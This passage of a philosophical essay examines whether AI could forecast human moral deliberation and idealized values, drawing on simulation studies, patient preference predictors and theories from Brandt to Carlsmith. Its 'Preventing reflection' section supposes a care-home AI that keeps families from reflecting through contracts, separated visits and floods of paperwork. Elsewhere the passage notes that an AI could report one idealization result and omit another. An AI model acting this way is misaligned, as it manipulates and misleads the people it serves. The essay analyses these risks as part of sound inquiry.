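| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |
| Range across all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

All six models ended with a majority against the reactors, but the real panel supported them. A prediction that opinion would stay at 57% would have been wrong by about 2 points, while the closest model was wrong by 10. Individual panelists may have changed their minds in both directions while the total stayed about the same, but the organizers didn't release the records that would show this.

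The agents also didn't seem to change their minds the way people do. When each agent could see only its own earlier statements, the final shares differed from those after a real exchange by at most 9 points. Jang and colleagues then gave the agents an argument against their position and varied its stated source. When the argument was presented as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. Marta listens to the doctor more than to her brother, so a simulation of her that responded mostly to its own earlier statements would miss how she changes her mind.

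When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. The citizens they simulated didn't act on this, so a model that simulates a group badly may still contain accurate information about it. But the question only required recalling a past event, and predicting a new one is harder.

The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators, and Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also didn't train the models on recordings of people deliberating, which was the central step in Leike's plan, so that plan is still untested. But models have also failed in a different setup. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) built simulated versions of 341 participants from their demographics and personalities, showed them competing opinions,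 and found that their beliefs developed in systematically different ways from those of the real people.

Predicting one step of a discussion looks easier. On the online forum Change My View, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), a language model rated replies on features such as how interesting they were, and a simpler statistical model used the ratings to predict which replies would succeed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measures people's beliefs throughout a conversation, not just before and after it, and uses the results to test a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its current beliefs. Such measurements could show where a simulated deliberation starts to go wrong.

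### Deciding for patients who can't speak

Doctors face a practical version of this problem when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. They often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Wendler and Annette Rid later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would use surveys to estimate what a patient with given characteristics would want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version that would use a language model trained on the patient's own writing.

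Supporters argue that such a program could be more accurate than relatives and spare them a painful decision. Critics object to treating someone according to what similar people want. Suppose Marta's father has a severe stroke and the program reports that 80% of retired engineers in his condition would refuse a feeding tube. That may be a good prediction of his choice, but it isn't his reason for refusing the tube. Training a model on his letters would partly address this objection because the letters contain some of his reasons. Others think his family should decide even if a program would predict his choice better.

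Researchers can measure the accuracy of these predictions only by asking people, while they can still answer, what they would want in imagined situations. At 75, Marta's father might have said that he would rather die than live with severe dementia. At 85, with severe dementia, he might enjoy his lunch and his view of the street. An AI could correctly predict both his earlier answer and his present contentment. His doctors might also want to know what he would choose if he could understand both and think them over, but he can no longer do that thinking, and no survey can show what he would have concluded. The medical case is also comparatively easy, because it involves only a few options and there are years of survey data about them.

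### Long chains of prediction

Suppose Marta's deliberation has 20 steps, and an AI predicts each one with 95% accuracy. In each step, she encounters an argument and reacts to it. If the AI's errors are independent and nothing corrects them, its chance of predicting every step correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step. With 100 steps and 95% accuracy per step, its chance of predicting them all correctly is about 0.6%.

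But the AI doesn't need to get every step right if it only wants to know where Marta ends up. She might learn how attached her father is to his neighbours from him, from the doctor or from the neighbours themselves, and it may not matter who tells her first. Suppose that a forecast that has gone wrong has some chance of getting back on course at each later step:

| Chance of recovering at each step | Chance of being on course after 20 steps |
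|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 91% |

How hard it is to predict moral deliberation therefore depends largely on whether different paths tend to reach the same conclusions. One reason they might is that people who suffer under a bad rule keep complaining about it, which gives others repeated chances to notice the problem. In simple mathematical models where people move towards the average of each other's opinions, everyone eventually agrees, and a small mistake about one person's starting opinion makes little difference. But *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that many such models fail to explain how opinions mix in real deliberation. It also cites Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together. In that case, a small error about who joins a discussion could grow with every round.

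A simulation that reaches the same result from different starting points may still be wrong. Before simulating the reactor poll, Jang and colleagues had groups of agents discuss seven other policy questions. Some groups started out unanimous for one side, some unanimous for the other, and some evenly split. On six of the questions, all three kinds of group ended with similar opinions. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion fell outside the range of the groups' final opinions. The simulated discussions moved the groups towards the model's default answer.

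### Forecasts that nobody can check

An online discussion, *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, distinguishes deliberation lasting 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours. Researchers could pay people to think about a question for 10 hours and compare their conclusions with a forecast, and a few determined volunteers might manage 100. Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work. A superhuman deliberation with thousands of copies, like the one in Christiano's proposal, could be longer than any human life.

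The best available evidence would be that an AI's forecasts were accurate for as long as anyone could check them. But an AI can learn rules that work within the range of its training and fail outside it, as did the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. People might mostly apply their existing principles when they deliberate for 10 hours, but start to question those principles when they deliberate for years. A model that had learned only from the shorter deliberations would then have little basis for predicting the longer ones.

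Predicting moral conclusions that nobody has yet reached also requires inventing moral arguments. An AI can't predict how Marta would respond to an argument that nobody has made unless it thinks of the argument itself. It must then work out whether and when people would have found the argument on their own, since hearing one argument early can affect how they respond to later ones. A very capable AI might be better at inventing moral arguments than any philosopher. That skill would help it produce a good moral theory, but wouldn't be enough to predict which theory humans would have reached.

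### Preventing reflection

An AI that only wants to avoid the consequences of people's reflection can try to stop them reflecting. In the earlier care-home example, the families had a 40% chance of turning against the bold plan, and foresight raised the AI's average score from 7 to 8.8. Suppose the AI can also have the families sign a long contract that makes their later opinions harmless to it, but lowers its score by 1. It then gets 9 without knowing anything about what they would conclude.

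Foresight still helps, because the AI could skip the contract when the families would stay content without it. It would then get 10 in 60% of cases and 9 in the rest, or 9.6 on average. So the contract reduces the value of foresight from 1.8 to 0.6. The AI would need to foresee only *whether* the families would turn against the plan, not their moral reasons for doing so.

Other methods require the AI to know even less. The home's AI could schedule visits so that families never meet, or send Marta so many forms in the evenings that she has no time to think. It would still have to know what prompts people to reflect, such as a quiet weekend or a friend with a similar story. This is easier to learn than where the reflection would lead, because the AI can observe when people start asking questions.

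Preventing a whole society from reflecting is much harder. People would notice a ban on discussing care homes, and the ban would give them something new to object to. An AI whose plans last decades and depend on public consent may find it easier to forecast moral change and adapt to it.

### Being able to run the forecast

An AI that could forecast ideal deliberation may have no reason to do so. For example, the home's AI would write the same things to Marta this week whatever she would conclude about her duties to her father after 10,000 hours of careful thought. But Christiano's AI would have a reason to run at least part of the forecast, because its goal refers to the result.

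The AI might not know whether it can predict how Marta would deliberate about morality. It could produce a long and plausible account of her reflections, including the arguments that persuaded her and the doubts she never resolved, without being able to tell whether she would have reasoned that way. Its developers would have the same difficulty. They could ask Marta whether she agreed with the account, but her answer would only show what she thinks after reading it.

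## Whether idealized values are definite enough to be known

Even an AI that could perfectly forecast Marta's deliberation, for 10,000 hours or any other length of time, would have to be told which deliberation to forecast. She could begin by reading her father's medical records or by spending a month in his spare room. She could think alone or argue with her brother, and stop when her views settle or when the time runs out. If all of these lead to the same conclusions, it makes sense to speak of a single set of values she would reach. Otherwise, her idealized values may not be definite enough for anyone to know.

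### What the theories idealize

Many philosophers have defined what is good for a person, or what is right, by what someone would want under ideal conditions. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea partly to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the people to judge between two options were those fully acquainted with both. Actual desires are a poor guide because people often don't know what they are choosing. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would be miserable. In another, someone who would love pineapple doesn't want it because he has never tasted it.

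Five of the best-known theories come from Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith.

| Theory | Whose attitudes count | How they are ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Firth (1952), on what is right | An imaginary observer's | The observer knows and vividly imagines every nonmoral fact, has no personal interests or passions, and is consistent and otherwise normal |
| Brandt (1979), on rational desires | The person's own | The person has repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind |
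| Railton (1986), on a person's good | Those of a better-informed version of the person, about what the actual person should want | This version has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning |
| Lewis (1989), on what is valuable | The person's own | The person imagines the thing in question as fully as possible |
| Smith (1994), on reasons for action | Those of a fully rational version of the person | This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires fit together |

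The changes vary greatly in size. The philosopher Bernard Williams would remove only false beliefs, such as a man's belief that the petrol he is about to drink is gin. A real person could attempt what Brandt describes, but nobody could become Firth's observer, who knows everything about everyone. That observer is no more attached to Marta's father than to any other old man, though the observer might approve of daughters who put their own fathers first.

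The theories can also give different verdicts on a single desire. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only if "repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Suppose Marta's mother taught her that good daughters never use care homes, and no amount of thinking about the facts would weaken Marta's wish to avoid using one. The wish is rational by Brandt's test, but by Smith's she might have to give it up because it conflicts with most of her other desires.

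### A volition for all of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version for all of humanity, as a first goal for a superintelligence. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is for box B. For humanity, the AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The third condition covers cases like Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but he is really acting out of hatred and wishes he were a person who didn't hate, so the AI would leave that decision out of his volition.

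Yudkowsky didn't specify how far to extrapolate, but he named three problems that could arise. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might not understand the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred. *Spread* is how widely the possible results vary. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.

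Yudkowsky thought an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He moved this rule out of the core design before he had finished the document, because he didn't want the programmers' first guesses to become permanent. He kept the requirement that the AI not force an answer. If humanity turned out not to want anything coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

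### Comparing whole lives

Several critics doubt that anyone could be as well informed as these theories require. To say which of her possible lives is best, an ideal Marta would have to know what living each one is like. In an example Sobel recalls from his own earlier criticism, a fully informed person would have to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, but once she had experienced one, none of the others could be her first. If she forgot each kiss before the next and remembered them all at the end, she would have to weigh impressions formed at different times, with different outlooks.

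The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. People can compare licorice and peach ice cream without changing their tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing what kind of person to be, and appreciating each life takes a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also asked why anyone should care what such an adviser wanted. If Marta's brother has little empathy, the wishes of a highly empathetic version of him may matter no more to him than a chocolate lover's order matters to someone who hates chocolate.

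Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require people to know everything about their options, not to theories based on what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing.

A superintelligence's ability to store descriptions of all Marta's possible lives doesn't answer these critics, because the theories depend on *Marta's* preferences between those lives. The AI would have to enlarge a simulated Marta's memory and sympathies until she could take in all the lives, and how it did so might determine what she preferred. Giving her only facts she can already take in avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose which ones.

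Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that the same facts can lead a person to want different things, depending on how they are presented. Marta could learn about the risk of falls from a statistic, a photograph of a broken hip, or her father's own account of the night he fell. Making the presentation as vivid as possible doesn't settle what she would want, since a vivid film of him laughing with his neighbours could sway her the other way.

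### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies idealizing people's values. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it ten o'clock, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because any reading would be correct. Enoch argued that, similarly, if Marta's desires make things good for her instead of just detecting what is good, there seems to be no reason to improve them first.

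Sobel replies that idealizing lets people respond to the option as it really is. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and might vary the order. The tester does this so that she can taste each flavour properly, and needn't have any idea which one should win. Similarly, if Marta wants the nearest home because she wrongly believes it has a night nurse, she is responding to a home that doesn't exist.

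This is a good reason to give Marta accurate information and the imagination to grasp it. It is a weaker reason to make her dispassionate, as Firth would, or more consistent, as Smith would. Sobel himself considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, despite the problem of the first kisses.

### Two procedures and two Martas

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that a theory of this kind, which had long been his best guess about ethics, can give anyone a single authoritative set of values. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot much more intelligent and check that the contents of the slot had not changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that an idealization procedure has to turn into definite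 values. Nobody can therefore choose between procedures by checking which one preserves the values that were already there.

Suppose that Marta accepts three claims, and that a number out of 10 shows how firmly she holds each:

- For his own safety, she should move her father even if he refuses (6).
- Nobody should move *her* against her will when she is his age (7).
- The same rule should apply to both of them (8).

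She can't consistently hold all three claims. An AI considers two ways of idealizing her values. In both, she learns all the facts, imagines them vividly, and resolves conflicts by giving up whichever claim she holds least firmly. The two ways differ only in whether she resolves the conflict before or after she imagines the facts.

| | Conflict first | Imagining first |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness of "move him for his safety" when she resolves the conflict | 6 | 9 |
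| Firmness of "nobody should move me" | 7 | 7 |
| Firmness of "the same rule for both" | 8 | 8 |
| What she gives up | Moving him for his safety | Her own right to refuse |
| What she ends up valuing more | Freedom | Safety |

When Marta starts by imagining, she pictures her father lying on the kitchen floor for eleven hours, and the first claim rises from 6 to 9. She concludes that he must move, and that someone should move her too when she is old. When she starts with the conflict, she decides that old people may run their own risks before she pictures him on the floor. The picture still horrifies her, but she now sees it as a risk that comes with a freedom her father is entitled to.

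Both Martas are fully informed and consistent, yet each can criticize the other. The one who values freedom says that horror distorted the other's judgment, and the one who values safety replies that the first made up her mind before she understood what a fall was like. Marta could also reconsider after every new experience, but that is a third procedure, and its result might depend on which experience came last.

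### Choosing between the procedures

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. The first is to find one that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has no facts left to learn. But both Martas have full information, so it doesn't favor either of them. If a person can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't help her settle a conflict between two things she wants.

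Full information may also change a person beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who longs for a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. This being tells Carlsmith he is making a terrible mistake when he leans towards a world of happy puppies instead. It might be right about what he would value, or it might just be an alien that used to be him. Similarly, he notes that few people deciding whether to put down a dog would consult a godlike being that had once been the dog.

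The second way is to go by Marta's present attitudes. She might think it wise to reason before looking at anything upsetting, then say the opposite the day after a visit to the hospital. Even if her preference were stable, it isn't obvious why her opinion about procedures should take priority over her wish to keep her father safe. And if her present opinion determines which procedure is right, she can't be wrong about it, yet people sometimes reject a way of thinking because of the conclusions it leads to.

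The third is to ask which procedure an idealized Marta would choose, but there are two idealized Martas, and each would probably choose the procedure that produced her. Carlsmith points out that a brainwashed person may also endorse the brainwashing, so this kind of approval is weak evidence for the procedure.

Yudkowsky saw that the reasoning could become circular, so he proposed starting from the present person and taking one step at a time. The AI asks what Marta would count as wisdom if she knew more, then asks that slightly wiser Marta what she would count as wisdom, and so on. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also favours small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and thinks they work well for fixing obvious faults. But the commenter concedes that even the simplest step involves a value judgement, because it can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.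 In Marta's case, the two results diverge at the first step.

### The hope that procedures converge

One reply is that reasonable procedures may in practice produce much the same values. The example stipulated that the order matters, and a real Marta might end up with the same values either way. Smith expected fully rational people to agree about what there is reason to do. Yudkowsky gave some reasons to hope that people would agree. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, which more knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

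Whether different idealization procedures lead to the same values is largely an empirical question, and an AI that could run thousands of them would be better placed than any philosopher to answer it. Carlsmith guesses that the result would depend a fair amount on where a person starts. Someone would also have to decide which procedures count as reasonable, because head injuries and brainwashing change people's values too. Carlsmith's harder case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether his idealization should include reading it, because by hypothesis procedures with and without the novel lead to different values.

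### Partial agreement

A more modest reply is that idealized values can be vague and still useful. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men clearly are. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. He also counts torturing cats as a real mistake for him, because no remotely plausible idealized version of him would want to do it.

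Suppose an AI ran 1,000 reasonable procedures on Marta and got these results:

| Question | Procedures that answer yes |
|---|---|
| Is it wrong for the home to hide that it has no night nurse? | 1,000 |
| Is it wrong to tell her father that the move is only for two weeks? | 940 |
| Should he move even if he refuses? | 510 |

The first question has a definite answer, because it doesn't matter which procedure is right. The last doesn't seem to have one. The second is less clear than it looks. The AI can't report a 94% chance that Marta's true values condemn the lie, because she may have no true values. The figure also depends on how the AI counts. If the 940 are slight variations on one procedure and the other 60 on another, the AI could fairly count the result as one against one.

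Partial agreement is more useful for ruling plans out than for choosing between the ones that remain. An AI could know that every reasonable version of Marta would condemn hiding the staffing, but find no answer to the question she most wants answered, whether to move her father.

Yudkowsky also allowed that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, so long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That works if all the endpoints are good by standards that people share. But people may disagree about whether two endpoints are both good if one protects old people from every fall and the other lets them run any risk.

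### If there is a moral truth to find

Enoch and other philosophers who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes can say that the right procedure is the one that best detects those facts, just as a good watch is one that shows the correct time.

In the comments under his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the view that there is a moral truth. In the first, everyone's ideal reflection ends at that truth, so good procedures for reflection would agree, and an AI could learn the truth by predicting the result of any of them. In the second, even ideal reflection can miss the truth. A perfect model of people would then be of limited help, because the truth isn't a fact about people, and the AI would need some other way to discover it. Carlsmith doubts both versions, partly because he has seen no good explanation of how human beliefs could come to match such facts.

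Another commenter thinks this may only show that people haven't been clever enough to find the explanation. He suggests treating idealization as a stopgap. Before anyone understood how science works, it might have been reasonable to define scientific truth as whatever an ideal version of oneself would believe. A better account of morality may one day replace the idealized self in the same way. If so, a superintelligence might discover something about what is right that no present theory describes, but what is right may not be what Marta wants, or even what she would want ideally.

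### What a perfect predictor would know

Suppose that no moral truth settles the matter and that reasonable procedures for idealizing values give different results. A perfect predictor could still know what Marta would value after each procedure, which procedure she would pick on a Monday morning and which after a visit to the hospital, and how philosophers would argue about her case. It would have nothing left to learn about her, but none of the facts it knew would determine which procedure counts.

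The two procedures for idealizing Marta give different results, and the predictor knows both, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts of a person all predict the same behaviour. More data or intelligence wouldn't help the predictor, because the question "what would Marta ideally value?" is incomplete until someone names a procedure. After that, the question usually has an answer, and a powerful enough AI might know it. Even then, Yudkowsky notes, chance events could leave a range of possible results instead of one.

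Anyone who chooses the procedure for idealizing values, including the AI, is making a value judgement. If the care home's AI told Marta that her idealized values favoured moving her father, it could be telling the truth about one procedure and leaving out the other. An honest AI could tell her about both and explain how they differ.

Carlsmith would have Marta treat her two idealized selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this view, Marta's final values don't exist until she chooses them. A perfect predictor could still foresee her choice, but that choice is a reflective judgement that depends on what she has heard and from whom. If the AI describes the two selves to her, her choice may depend on which one it describes first.
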